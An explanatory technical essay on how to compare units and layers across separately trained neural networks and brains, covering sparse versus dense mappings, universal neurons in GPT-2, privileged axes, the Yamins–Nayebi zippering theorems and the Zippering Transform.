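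The stated justification for requiring nonnegative weights is that ReLU units pass on only positive activations, so a mapping with negative weights might use information that the next layer cannot access. However, the next layer can itself give positive activations negative weights, and trained networks routinely do, which weakens the argument. For example, the next layer can subtract a landscape unit's activation from a face unit's, just as a regression can.

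Subtraction can also be legitimate. Suppose $s_1$ carries the target signal plus a background signal, such as the overall brightness of the image, and $s_2$ carries only the background. The target is then $s_1-s_2$, and unrestricted regression reaches an R² of 1. If the target and background signals are independent and equally strong, the best prediction under the positivity constraint is half of $s_1$, and R² drops to 0.5. The constraint makes sense for asking which units respond to the same things, but it can badly underestimate how much information two layers share.

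### From strict to flexible mappings

Ridge and lasso are two of several ways to limit a mapping. The table below lists these methods roughly from strictest to most flexible, along with the changes to the source that do not affect each one's result.

| Mapping | What it can do | Changes it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching | Pair each source unit with one target unit | Reordering units |
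| Soft matching | Pair units, splitting them between partners if the layers differ in size | Reordering units |
| Sparse linear | Add up a few weighted source units | Reordering units |
| Orthogonal (Procrustes) | Rotate or reflect the whole space | Reordering, rotation, reflection |
| Unrestricted linear | Add up any number of weighted source units | Any invertible linear blend |
| Nonlinear | Apply curves, thresholds and products | Any change the mapping can undo |

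One-to-one matching requires layers of equal size. Khosla and Williams developed soft matching for layers of different sizes, using a method from the mathematics of transport. Each of the $p$ source units starts with $1/p$ of the material, and each of the $q$ target units must receive $1/q$. A plan $P$ lists how much goes from each source unit to each target unit, so its entries cannot be negative, its rows sum to $1/p$ and its columns sum to $1/q$. The score is the average correlation under the best plan:

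$$s=\max_P\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,\mathrm{corr}(x_i,y_j)$$

When the layers have equal size, the best plan is a one-to-one matching.

These quotas prevent a wide layer from looking similar to everything. Suppose layer A has three units, layer B has three unrelated ones, and layer C has copies of all six. Semi-matching, which pairs each unit with its best partner, scores both A and B as perfect matches for C, although A and B have nothing in common. Under soft matching, each unit in A holds a third of the material, but its copy in C has room for only a sixth. The rest has to go to unrelated units, so A scores 0.5 against C, and so does B. Khosla and Williams consider this the more sensible result. Soft matching also gives the same score in both directions, which semi-matching and regression generally don't.

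The order in the table is only partial. Reordering units is a special case of rotating or reflecting the space, so every one-to-one matching is an orthogonal mapping, and every orthogonal mapping is linear. But of the sparse and orthogonal mappings, neither group contains the other. For example, a rotation that blends a thousand units isn't sparse, while a mapping that copies one source unit into two target units is sparse but stretches the space in one direction, so it isn't orthogonal. Soft matching between layers of unequal size doesn't fit neatly within the orthogonal mappings either.

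Ridge and lasso have no fixed place in the table because both can produce any linear mapping as the penalty falls. Wu and colleagues compared three of the other mappings (soft matching, Procrustes and unrestricted linear) and found that the stricter ones better distinguished families of vision models.

Some studies don't need a strict mapping. Ivanova and colleagues point out that a study that tests only whether some information is present can use a nonlinear mapping, provided it predicts held-out data. They also prefer to rank mappings by complexity rather than divide them into linear and nonlinear, since a linear mapping with millions of free weights may be more complex than a nonlinear one with ten.

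### Sparsity and the amount of data

Lasso can also have a statistical advantage, whether or not single units are meaningful. If each target unit depends on only a few source units, a method that looks for those few needs less data. Ng studied this in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* for logistic regression, which predicts categories. With an L1 penalty, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features. For any method whose predictions stay the same when the feature space is rotated, it grows at least linearly in the worst case.

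*Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse* (Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani, 2025) calculates the size of the benefit for linear regression. The paper aims to predict a network's features from brain scans, but its analysis applies to any source and target. A "teacher" model generates artificial data with a known mapping, and a "student" model is fitted to recover that mapping. The source has $d$ independent units, and each target unit is the sum of $s$ randomly chosen source units, scaled to variance 1, plus noise. For each target unit, the student keeps the source units most correlated with it and fits a ridge regression only to those. Lasso differs slightly from this procedure, but it would fit the same framework if a ridge regression were then fitted to the units it selects.

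The error depends on how many source units the student keeps and on its hit rate, the fraction of the relevant units among them. With 1,000 source units, 200 inputs and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, ordinary ridge regression on all the units has an expected squared error of about 0.81 by their formula, compared with 1.01 for always guessing the mean. Ridge's expected error is the same whether or not the true mapping is sparse.

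Choosing source units at random never helps. If each target unit depends on just 10 source units, keeping the 50 most correlated ones captures about 99% of the relevant units, and the error falls to about 0.02. If each target unit depends on 500 source units, keeping the 500 most correlated captures only 54% of the relevant ones, and the error is about 0.91, which is worse than keeping all the source units.

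Their simulations with 1,000 units agreed closely with the formulas, even when the teacher's weights were uneven or the source was noisy. When neighbouring source units were correlated, the error rose above the prediction for larger datasets, probably because the student kept the wrong units. Correlated units are normal in trained networks, so the gains there may be smaller than the theory predicts.

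Otsuka and colleagues also found a limit on ridge regression that no choice of penalty removes. If all the target units share one penalty, the prediction for a new input is always a weighted sum of the target responses recorded during fitting:

$$\hat y=\sum_{k=1}^{n} m_k\,y^{(k)}$$

With 1,200 images and 4,096 target units, the predictions can vary in at most 1,200 of the 4,096 possible dimensions. Otsuka and colleagues call this output dimension collapse. In their brain data, which also had 1,200 images but far more target features, the unavoidable error from this limit made up 70% of the total error for natural images and 40% for artificial shapes. A sparse regression can escape the limit by using different source units for different target units, but it reduced the error only modestly on the same data. The noise in the scans was about five times as large as the signal, and sparsity does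 little to reduce the error that noise causes.

The statistical argument is weaker for two artificial networks, because the activations have no such noise and it is easy to collect them for another 10,000 images. As the data grow, the penalty chosen by cross-validation will tend to shrink, and lasso will start to include source units that improve the prediction only slightly. A researcher who wants a sparse mapping for scientific reasons may therefore have to keep the penalty above the cross-validated value and accept a somewhat lower R². Doing so makes sense only if single units recur from one trained network to the next.

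## Do separately trained networks share individual units?

A sparse mapping can find a unit's counterpart only if the other network has one. Li and colleagues looked for them in four ImageNet networks they had trained from different seeds. Later studies used better baselines, but this experiment already showed most of the pattern.

### Four networks with one architecture

The networks were based on AlexNet, an influential 2012 image classifier with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) followed by three fully connected layers. Li and colleagues ran ImageNet's validation photographs through the networks and correlated every unit in a layer of one network with every unit in the same layer of another. They then paired the units one to one and, separately, by semi-matching, which lets several units share a partner.

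In conv1, both methods gave most units the same partner. The best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst had correlations near 0.3. Where the methods disagreed, the one-to-one pairs were often much less correlated, possibly because the networks devote different numbers of units to the same subject. If one network has six units for faces and the other has five, one of the six ends up with a partner that has little to do with faces. Replacing correlation with mutual information, which also captures nonlinear relationships, changed only one of the eight best conv1 pairs.

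The table shows the results for deeper layers. Its second column gives the share of units in one network that had no partner in the other with a correlation above 0.5. This is a lenient standard, since at 0.5 one unit accounts for only a quarter of the other's variance. The remaining columns give the average error of lasso mappings between the layers, for penalties from zero to $10^{-1}$.

| Layer | No partner above 0.5 | Error, no penalty | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-1}$ |
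|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 17% | 0.170 | 0.162 | 0.172 | 0.484 | 0.517 |
| conv2 | 37% | 0.372 | 0.337 | 0.392 | 0.518 | 0.514 |
| conv3 | 63% | 0.434 | 0.383 | 0.462 | 0.497 | 0.496 |
| conv4 | 92% | 0.478 | 0.423 | 0.477 | 0.489 | 0.488 |
| conv5 | 75% | 0.484 | 0.439 | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.477 |

The strongest penalty should push nearly all the weights to zero, so the errors in the last column are roughly what we would get by predicting each unit's mean. Relative to this baseline, the unpenalised mapping reduces the error by about two-thirds in conv1, a little over a quarter in conv2 and only about 2% in conv4.

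In the first two layers, a penalty of $10^{-3}$ set most of the weights to zero and hardly raised the error. For conv1, Li and colleagues preferred a slightly stronger penalty of $10^{-2.6}$, which left an average of 4.7 source units per target unit and an error of 0.235. For conv2 they used $10^{-3}$, which left an average of 2.5. The conv2 mapping explains only about a quarter of the variance, however, so some target units may have so few source units because no others in the source layer helped much to predict them.

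From conv3 onwards the mappings predicted poorly even without a penalty, and the researchers said they did not fully understand why. One possibility they raise is that the fitting procedure may have found a poor solution, and the reported errors give some support to this. In every layer, a penalty of $10^{-4}$ gave a lower error than no penalty. That cannot happen on the fitting data if both fits are complete, because the unpenalised fit minimises exactly this error. Overfitting could explain it if the errors come from held-out images, but a conv3 mapping has only 147,456 weights and each image supplies 169 positions. Stopping too early, after 4,500 steps, seems at least as likely. I would therefore not treat these errors as evidence that the deeper layers are unrelated. The pairwise correlations also fell sharply in these layers, and that is harder to dismiss because they involve no fitting.

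Li and colleagues used the results to revisit an old debate over whether networks store information locally, in single units, or distribute it over many. A unit with a close partner in another network suggests a local code, because training found the same direction twice. A unit that can be predicted only by combining a few source units suggests a slightly distributed code. If only dense mappings, which combine many source units, had worked, the code would have looked fully distributed, with each unit an arbitrary axis of a large space. They concluded that the first two layers mix local and slightly distributed codes. When they grouped units by their mapping weights, they also found small clusters, such as four units in each network that spanned similar four-dimensional spaces. In their view, networks share many of these small spaces but use different axes within them.

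### Are the matches better than chance?

In a wide layer, a unit's best match in the other network will correlate with it somewhat even if the networks share no individual units, because there are so many candidates. A random rotation of one layer provides a baseline, because it mixes the units without losing information. If the original units were arbitrary directions, these mixtures would match the other network just as well. A better match for the original units therefore means that the networks have privileged axes, so the response patterns of single units recur across networks.

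Khosla and Williams looked for privileged axes in early and late layers of convolutional networks that differed in their random seed, their architecture (ResNet20 or VGG16) or their training images (CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs). In each case the units lined up better than chance. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2025), Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues found consistent axes between the brains of different individuals, between artificial networks with different architectures and learning objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input, such as images or sounds. The artificial networks had no built-in knowledge of what matters to humans, so these axes can arise without it.

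*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) found less evidence of shared units. Networks could not undo an arbitrary rotation of a hidden layer, so the axes matter within each network, but even wide networks trained from different seeds did not converge on the same axes. These results are compatible with the others, since units can match better than random blends of units and still be far from identical. For anyone fitting a sparse mapping, the size of this advantage therefore matters as much as its existence.

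### Recurring neurons in language models

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. At every layer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. Both add their output to the residual stream. Researchers usually call the MLP's hidden units neurons. Each neuron has its own nonlinear function, while the units of the residual stream have none.

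In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, trained from different random seeds. They ran 100 million tokens of text through all five and found each neuron's closest match, by correlation, in each of the other four copies. They subtracted from each correlation the best one found after a random, approximate rotation of the match's layer, and called a neuron universal if the difference averaged more than 0.5.

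In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3%. The share was 4.16% in the small GPT-2 and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, another small language model. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have a smaller share of universal neurons, but size cannot be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M is close in size to the small GPT-2 and has a share close to that of the medium one.

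The neurons that recurred were usually easy to interpret. Many responded to one particular word or part of a word, and for 18 of the 26 English letters there was a neuron that fired mainly on that letter. Others responded to a comma in the previous token, to a token's position in the text, or to topics such as places in Japan. The recurring neurons were silent most of the time and occasionally very active, as expected of units that detect one specific thing. A neuron with a close partner in one copy tended to have close partners in all of them, and partners tended to lie at similar depths. Still, Gurnee and colleagues take the low overall share of recurring neurons as evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit of analysis for most of what a network does.

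The share of neurons counted as universal depends heavily on the threshold. In a follow-up on five small GPT-2 models, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) found that after 300,000 training steps, 11.33% of neurons were universal at a threshold of 0.4, 5.71% at 0.5 and 2.41% at 0.6. At the 0.5 threshold, the share had been 4.74% after 100,000 steps, and more than 80% of neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The researchers also report that silencing the universal neurons changed the model's predictions far more than silencing all the others. Since the others made up about 94% of the neurons, this would mean that most neurons contribute little to the model's predictions, a surprising result that needs replication.

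Some neurons recur even between model families, which differ in more than their seed. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) counted these neurons, known as Rosetta Neurons, in language models and in image models with about 80 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger models had more of them, but their number grew more slowly than the number of parameters. This alone does not show that they make up a smaller share of the neurons in larger models, because the total number of neurons also grows more slowly than the number of parameters. Doubling a network's width doubles its neurons but roughly quadruples its weights.

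In the residual stream, the evidence for privileged axes is consistent but weak. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 language models from six families using 627 sentences. It matched each target unit to its best source unit on some of the sentences, then measured the correlation on others. Across 12 model pairs that each included Pythia-160M, the correlation averaged 0.27 for the original units and 0.25 after a random rotation, and it was higher for the original units in every pair. A correlation of 0.27 means that the best single unit predicts only about 7% of a target unit's variance.

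De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that would make the axes match as well as possible. It scored far higher than the original axes for every model, so most of what the models share lies in directions that don't line up with any single unit. They call the axes "partially canonical". They report that the original axes come much closer to the best rotation in image networks, and suggest that the gap may be larger for language because the same activations have to encode grammar, word meaning and context at once.

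Most of the original axes' advantage comes from training. In pairs of Pythia models with different seeds, the gap between original and rotated axes averaged 0.003 before training, which was not statistically significant, and 0.014 at the end. Most of the increase came after about 60 billion tokens of training.

### Features that are not single units

If networks share directions that don't match any single unit, we could look for those directions directly. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to represent a layer's activations with a few active features from a large dictionary and to reconstruct the activations from them. Each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, so it can involve many units.

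Researchers normally train a separate autoencoder for each model. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) instead trained one shared dictionary of features for four language models from different families, each with about a billion parameters. Each model kept its own encoder and decoder. The shared dictionary explained an average of 80.3% of the variance in the models' activations, compared with 83.1% for separate dictionaries. When each model chose its active features independently, the correlations between a shared feature's activations in different models were 1.8 times as high as those for features from separate dictionaries matched after training.

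This shows that one set of features can describe all four models almost as well as four separate sets. It does not show that the models would have produced the same features independently, because each model's features were trained to reconstruct the other models' activations. Ognev and colleagues also used the dictionary to predict one model's activations from another's, and explained about 75% of the variance. The dictionary outperformed the best linear mapping between the raw activations for all 12 source–target combinations, but the comparison favours it because the choice of active features depended partly on the target model.

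Autoencoders trained separately on the same network can learn different features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders from different seeds on the same activations and estimated how likely each feature was to reappear. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next token. The unstable features mattered less individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms of words. Together, however, they spanned similar small subspaces each time, which different autoencoders divided into features differently. Li and colleagues reported a similar pattern for units, but they compared different networks. When a feature found in one network is missing from another, the cause may therefore be the autoencoder rather than a difference between the networks.

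There is similar evidence for vision. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from image networks with different architectures, tasks and training data, and found a common set that many networks learned. Reducing a network to fewer than 10 of its most universal dimensions hardly affected its similarity to human brain scans. But a dimension can be a blend of many units, so a sparse mapping can miss this kind of agreement when a dense one can detect it.

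### Why a nonlinear function can make units match

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, two networks that agree under a dense mapping must also agree unit by unit. This offers an explanation for why single units recur across networks.

The theory starts from the sums that go into a layer's nonlinear function. Let $z^A(x)$ be the list of these sums in network A for input $x$, and $z^B(x)$ the corresponding list in network B. The networks are weakly aligned at that layer if an affine map, which is a linear mapping plus a constant, turns one list into the other for every input in the task:

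$$z^B(x)=T\,z^A(x)+a$$

The matrix $T$ must not lose any information. Weak alignment is therefore what a dense regression with a perfect score would find, if we recorded the activations before the nonlinear function. The networks are strongly aligned if each unit in A also has its own partner in B that carries the same signal, apart from a scale factor:

$$z^B_{\pi(j)}(x)=\alpha_j\,z^A_j(x)$$

Here $\pi(j)$ is the partner of unit $j$, and $\alpha_j$ is any nonzero number. A mapping with one source unit per target unit would detect strong alignment.

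A rotated layer is weakly aligned with the original but not strongly aligned. To see what the nonlinear function does to such a pair, suppose A has two ReLU units with sums $z_1$ and $z_2$, and B's sums are the same two values rotated by 45 degrees (with a reflection):

$$\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

The table follows four inputs through both networks.

| A before ReLU | A after ReLU | B before ReLU | B after ReLU |
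|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) | (1.41, 0) |
| (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1.41) | (0, 1.41) |
| (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, −1.41) | (0, 0) |
| (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (−1.41, 0) | (0, 0) |

Before the ReLU, a regression from A to B would have an R² of 1. After it, no affine map turns A's values into B's. A's first and last rows add up to (1, 1), and so do its middle two, so any affine map from A to B would make the same two sums equal in B. But B's first and last rows add up to (1.41, 0), and its middle two to (0, 1.41). If the four inputs are equally common, the best affine map from A to B has an R² of only 2/3. No function, linear or not, can recover A's values perfectly from B's, because B gives the last two inputs identical values and A does not.

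Suppose the next layer of each network takes a weighted sum of these values, and A's next layer gives both of its units nonzero weight. B's next layer can't produce the same result, or any invertible affine transformation of it. Two networks whose units are rotated versions of each other can therefore match at one layer, but the ReLU between the layers prevents them from matching at the next, so a match at both layers rules out such a rotation.

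The argument applies only to units that affect the next layer, and it requires enough different inputs. If A's next layer uses only the first unit, whose values on these four inputs are 1, 1, 0 and 0, then B can reproduce those values by adding its own two values and dividing by 1.41. This formula fails on a fifth input with sums (1, 2), where A's first unit gives 1 and the formula gives 1.5.

Yamins and Nayebi capture this by defining a "used" unit. A ReLU unit is used if its sum is positive for some of the task's inputs and negative for others, and if the next layer gives it a nonzero weight. The ReLU has no effect on a unit whose sum is always positive, and a unit whose sum is always negative outputs zero.

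Their main theorem is that if two networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, every used unit in the earlier layer of A has an exact partner in B. The proof relies on the bend in the ReLU. When a used unit's sum passes through zero, the sums at the next layer change slope. An affine map cannot create such a bend, or remove one without losing information, so B's sums must bend at the same inputs, and B must have a unit whose sum crosses zero there. That unit's sum is also an affine function of A's sums, so it must be a multiple of the used unit's sum in A. For softplus, which is smooth, the proof uses the function's curvature instead.

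The theorem also gives a lower bound on the share of units that match:

$$\text{share of A's units with an exact partner in B}\;\ge\;\frac{m}{d}$$

Here $d$ is the width of A's layer, and $m$ measures how demanding the task is. It is the smallest number of units that a network of the same general architecture can use in that layer and still perform as well as required. If a layer has 3,072 units and the task cannot be done with fewer than 1,536, at least half the units have exact partners. The theorem does not guarantee that the unused units match.

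A perfect dense regression fit at two adjacent layers would guarantee that a sparse one also exists, at least for the units that are used. Yamins and Nayebi even suggest that researchers stop looking for the one right measure of similarity between models and brains.

### From exact agreement to whole networks

Real networks never agree exactly, so the theorem also has a soft version. When the affine fits at both layers have small errors, most of the units that the task requires have approximate partners. The guaranteed share is $m/d$ minus a term that grows with the square of those errors and with the accuracy required of each match. The share approaches $m/d$ as the errors approach zero, but the size of the subtracted term depends on a constant that Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated for any real architecture. For a particular pair of networks, the term could be negligible or large enough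 to eliminate the guarantee.

Both versions assume that the networks already agree at two layers. The "zippering" theorem explains how this agreement could come from the task. The argument starts at the end of the network, where two networks trained on the same task should produce similar results. If the final sums agree up to an affine map, the units one layer earlier must match. Matching units are also weakly aligned, so the argument applies again to the layer before, and so on towards the input. Yamins and Nayebi had known the outline of the adjacent-layer theorem for some years, but key steps of the zippering proofs emerged while they were working with ChatGPT-5.5-Pro.

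Zippering requires minimal networks, in which no unit in a layer is redundant given the others. It can also fail for a vanishingly small share of the possible weight combinations. In the soft version, each step towards the input can multiply the error by a constant. If that constant were 2, a disagreement at the output could become about 1,000 times larger after ten layers. Two deep networks would then need to agree extremely closely at the output for the theorem to guarantee anything about their early layers.

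In transformers, the theorems apply to the MLP neurons and, in a modified form, to the attention heads. They do not predict privileged axes in the residual stream, where no nonlinear function acts on the units separately. Yamins and Nayebi use this to explain why earlier tests on the residual streams of vision transformers found no sign of matching units.

The small advantage that de Varda and colleagues measured in the residual stream therefore needs another explanation. They point to Adam, a common training method that scales each weight's update separately and so treats the original axes differently from rotated ones. A residual unit could also inherit its response pattern from a few MLP neurons that feed into it strongly. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) describes a more general effect, in which activation functions pick out particular directions and training can then draw a layer's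 activations towards or away from them.

### Do large networks meet the conditions?

The GPT-2 results allow a rough test of the theory. Most MLP neurons in GPT-2 probably count as used, since training is unlikely to leave a neuron's outgoing weights at exactly zero or to keep its sum on one side of zero for every possible text. If the copies agreed exactly up to an affine map, most neurons should then have near-perfect partners, but only 1–5% passed a threshold well short of that. This doesn't refute the theorem, which Yamins and Nayebi prove for ReLU and softplus and only expect to extend to GELU, the nonlinear function GPT-2 uses. If it does extend, the networks must fail at least one of its conditions.

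Exact agreement is the most obvious assumption to fail. Thobani and colleagues found that the sums before the nonlinear function are close to linearly related in networks that differ only in their seed. This is encouraging, but without the missing constants nobody knows whether the relationship is close enough. At the output, networks can be equally accurate and still disagree on individual predictions. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) took 20 pairs of networks with different training histories and gave both networks in each pair the same further training. After 10,000 updates, their average accuracies were 98.6% and 98.5%, but they disagreed on 2.74% of individual predictions. A measure of the difference between their internal representations also remained clearly above zero. These were small networks on a task they had nearly mastered, so larger networks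 could behave differently. But if early layers depend on close agreement at the output, as in the zippering theorem, a disagreement of a few percent may be too much.

Minimality is also doubtful. Gurnee and colleagues were surprised by how many universal neurons had near-duplicates in the same model, including 105 that responded to the marker at the beginning of a text. Their weights showed that few were exact copies, so the near-duplicates may differ on rarer inputs or may average out each other's errors. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that a network with spare capacity can add, duplicate or rescale features without changing what it computes. The used units can still have partners when a layer contains exact duplicates, but the duplicates weaken the bound. If every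 unit in a layer has an exact copy, $m/d$ cannot exceed one half.

Yamins and Nayebi reply that a network can have far more weights than it needs without having far more units than it needs. The relevant comparison is between $m$ and the width of one layer, and typical widths are modest relative to the difficulty of the tasks. A common vision transformer has 3,072 hidden units in each MLP, and language models have to predict almost any kind of text. They also cite scaling laws, which describe how performance improves regularly as models, data and computing power grow together, as a sign that extra capacity is still useful. They conclude that $m/d$ is probably moderate or high in many real networks.

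That is plausible, but improvement with scale is only indirect evidence about a single layer, because the definition of $m$ allows every other layer to adjust. Suppose a 24-layer transformer could be retrained with one MLP switched off and lose only a little accuracy. If the required performance allows for that loss, $m$ for that layer is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. If the network must match the original's full performance, $m$ could be close to $d$. Any estimate of $m/d$ therefore has to come with the performance level it assumes.

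The low share of matching neurons in GPT-2 could thus reflect spare units, imperfect agreement between the networks, or both. Yamins and Nayebi propose estimating $m$ directly, for instance by narrowing one layer, retraining the network and finding the width at which performance starts to drop. If a layer where few units match needed close to its full width, imperfect agreement would be the more likely explanation.

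## Do sparse or dense mappings better identify corresponding parts?

Researchers may find a false match between parts of two networks if the mapping is so flexible that it can predict a target from a source that has little in common with it. They may also miss a real match if the mapping is too strict to predict well between parts that do correspond.

Prince and colleagues worried mainly about false matches and recommend sparse, positive mappings. Thobani and colleagues found that strict mappings miss too many real matches and that dense mappings identify corresponding parts better. Jacob Prince is an author of both papers. An early version of the second, *Inter-animal transforms as a guide to model-brain comparison*, appeared at the same workshop as the first.

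### Predicting a face area from scene units

Prince and colleagues chose a case where the right answer seems obvious. The fusiform face area (FFA) is a region of the human brain that responds more strongly to faces than to other things, and people with damage there have trouble recognising faces. The researchers picked the 100 units most selective for faces and the 100 most selective for scenes from one fully connected layer of an AlexNet trained without labels. They used each group separately to predict scans of the FFA in four people. A scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, each containing a very large number of neurons.

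For each voxel, they fitted eight regressions on 1,000 photographs: ordinary least squares, ridge, lasso and elastic net, each with and without a positivity constraint. On 515 other photographs, the regressions without the constraint predicted the FFA equally well from face units and from scene units. With the constraint, face units predicted it about as well as before, but scene units did much worse.

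Positivity therefore distinguished the two groups, which lasso could not do on its own even though it is the sparse method.

Prince and colleagues' tuning reorientation score, Θ, measures how much a mapping relies on source units that respond differently from the target. Let $f_i$ be the list of source unit $i$'s responses to the images, $t$ the corresponding list for the target, and $w_i$ the unit's weight in the mapping. Then

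$$d_i=1-\frac{f_i\cdot t}{\lVert f_i\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}\qquad\qquad \Theta=\frac{\sum_i |w_i|\,d_i}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

The distance $d_i$ is 0 if the unit responds in proportion to the target, 1 if their responses are unrelated and 2 if they are exactly opposite. Θ is the average of these distances, with more weight on the units the mapping relies on most.

Suppose we have two photographs of faces and two of landscapes. The target's standardised responses are 1, 1, −1 and −1. One source unit, the face unit, gives the same responses, and another, the scene unit, gives −1, −1, 1 and 1. At least three mappings predict the target perfectly:

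| Mapping | Sum of absolute weights | Sum of squared weights | Θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face unit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 × scene unit | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| ½ × face unit − ½ × scene unit | 1 | ½ | 1 |

Lasso penalises the sum of absolute weights, which is the same for all three mappings, so it does not favour the face unit. Ridge penalises the squared weights, which favours the blend. If no weight may be negative, only the first mapping remains.

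In the FFA experiment, Θ was much higher for the scene units than for the face units, even when both groups predicted equally well. Sparsity made a smaller difference. Among the regressions with the positivity constraint, lasso best balanced accurate prediction with low Θ, and it improved further when the researchers tuned the penalty. Before tuning, they had set the penalty to 0.1 for every method, but that value is not necessarily equally strong in ridge and lasso.

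The balance also favours lasso because of how Prince and colleagues calculated Θ for the brain data, which has little to do with finding the right units. They compared each source unit with the mapping's predictions instead of the recorded responses. If a mapping gives a positive weight to one unit and zero to all the others, its prediction is a rescaled copy of that unit, and Θ is 0 no matter how badly the mapping predicts the brain. A low Θ is therefore informative only when the prediction score is also high.

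They repeated the comparison with 106 networks, this time predicting both the FFA and the parahippocampal place area, which responds to scenes. Face units and scene units again predicted about equally well, with face units if anything slightly better for both areas. Θ was higher whenever the units and the brain area preferred different things. This shows that the problem isn't limited to one AlexNet. However, all 106 comparisons used ridge regression without the positivity constraint, so they don't test whether sparse or positive mappings would help in other networks.

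The experiment also relies on a network's face units being the right counterparts for the FFA. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* (2026) questions this, reporting that category-selective units in networks lack the stable response profiles of the brain areas they supposedly resemble. It also tried predicting those areas without the category-selective units, and with only those units, and concluded that these units are "neither necessary nor sufficient". We would expect them to be unnecessary if the regressions allowed negative weights, because other units could then stand in for them. The finding that they are insufficient is more of a problem for Prince and colleagues, since it suggests that the FFA responds to things that a network's face units do not capture.

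### The strictest mapping that still works

Thobani and colleagues look for the strictest class of mappings that still maps between members of the same population as accurately as possible, which they call the inter-animal transform class. One class is stricter than another if it is a proper subset of it, as one-to-one matchings are a proper subset of linear mappings. No two mice have identical brains, but the same visual area presumably has much the same function in each. A class that cannot relate that area in one mouse to the same area in another is therefore too strict for comparing a network with a mouse, and a class that allows transformations beyond those needed to relate one mouse to another is too flexible.

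The same idea works for artificial networks if the population consists of copies trained from different seeds. Nobody can test every possible class of mappings, so Thobani and colleagues compared familiar ones. They measured how accurately each class predicted a layer from the same layer in another copy, and how specific it was, meaning how well its scores separated corresponding layers from others.

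Their main measure of specificity was the silhouette score. Take a layer of one network, and let $a$ be its average dissimilarity to the same layer in the other networks and $b$ its average dissimilarity to all the other layers. Its score is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A score near 1 means that corresponding layers look far more alike than other layers, and a score near 0 means that the mapping hardly distinguishes corresponding layers from others. The table shows three invented cases, using 1 − R² as the dissimilarity.

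| Mapping | R² for the same layer | R² for other layers | $a$ | $b$ | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| Intermediate | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Very flexible | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The strict mapping predicts the right layer three times as well as the wrong ones, but it gets the lowest silhouette score because even the right layers look quite dissimilar under this mapping. A mapping must therefore predict well to get a high silhouette score. This follows from what Thobani and colleagues want, but it means their two tests are not independent.

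They ran these tests on copies of an AlexNet with softplus units and added noise, which made the units behave more like neurons. Soft matching did worse than ridge regression on both accuracy and specificity. It even gave layers 2 and 3 a lower similarity score than layers 2 and 4. They also tested a much more flexible mapping, a seven-layer network. It predicted the corresponding layer better than ridge regression did, but it made different layers look more alike, so its specificity was only slightly higher.

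### Accounting for the nonlinear function

The most successful mapping in this experiment was dense but not a plain linear regression. Linear regression in these networks predicts the sums going into the softplus better than the activations coming out. To see why, suppose a source layer has two units with sums $z_1$ and $z_2$, and a target unit in another network has the sum $z_1+z_2$. Softplus turns a sum $z$ into $\ln(1+e^z)$.

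| $z_1$, $z_2$ | Source activations | Target sum | Target activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, −2 | 2.13, 0.13 | 0 | 0.69 |
| −2, 2 | 0.13, 2.13 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0, 0 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 2, 2 | 2.13, 2.13 | 4 | 4.02 |

Before the softplus, adding the two source sums gives the target sum exactly. After the softplus, no weighted sum plus a constant fits all four rows. Fitting the first two rows requires equal weights on the two source units. With equal weights, the first and third rows have the same prediction only if both weights are zero, and then the prediction for the fourth row is wrong.

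The fit recovers at the next layer. Each network has learned weights that suit its own activations, and both networks use the resulting weighted sums for the same task, so the two sets of sums are again close to linearly related.

Thobani and colleagues built a mapping around this pattern, which they call the Zippering Transform:

1. Undo the softplus in the source by turning each activation $y$ back into its sum, $\ln(e^y-1)$.
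2. Apply a fitted linear mapping to the sums.
3. Apply the softplus to the result.

In the first row of the table, the activations 2.13 and 0.13 become 2 and −2 again. Their sum is 0, and the softplus turns that into 0.69, which is correct.

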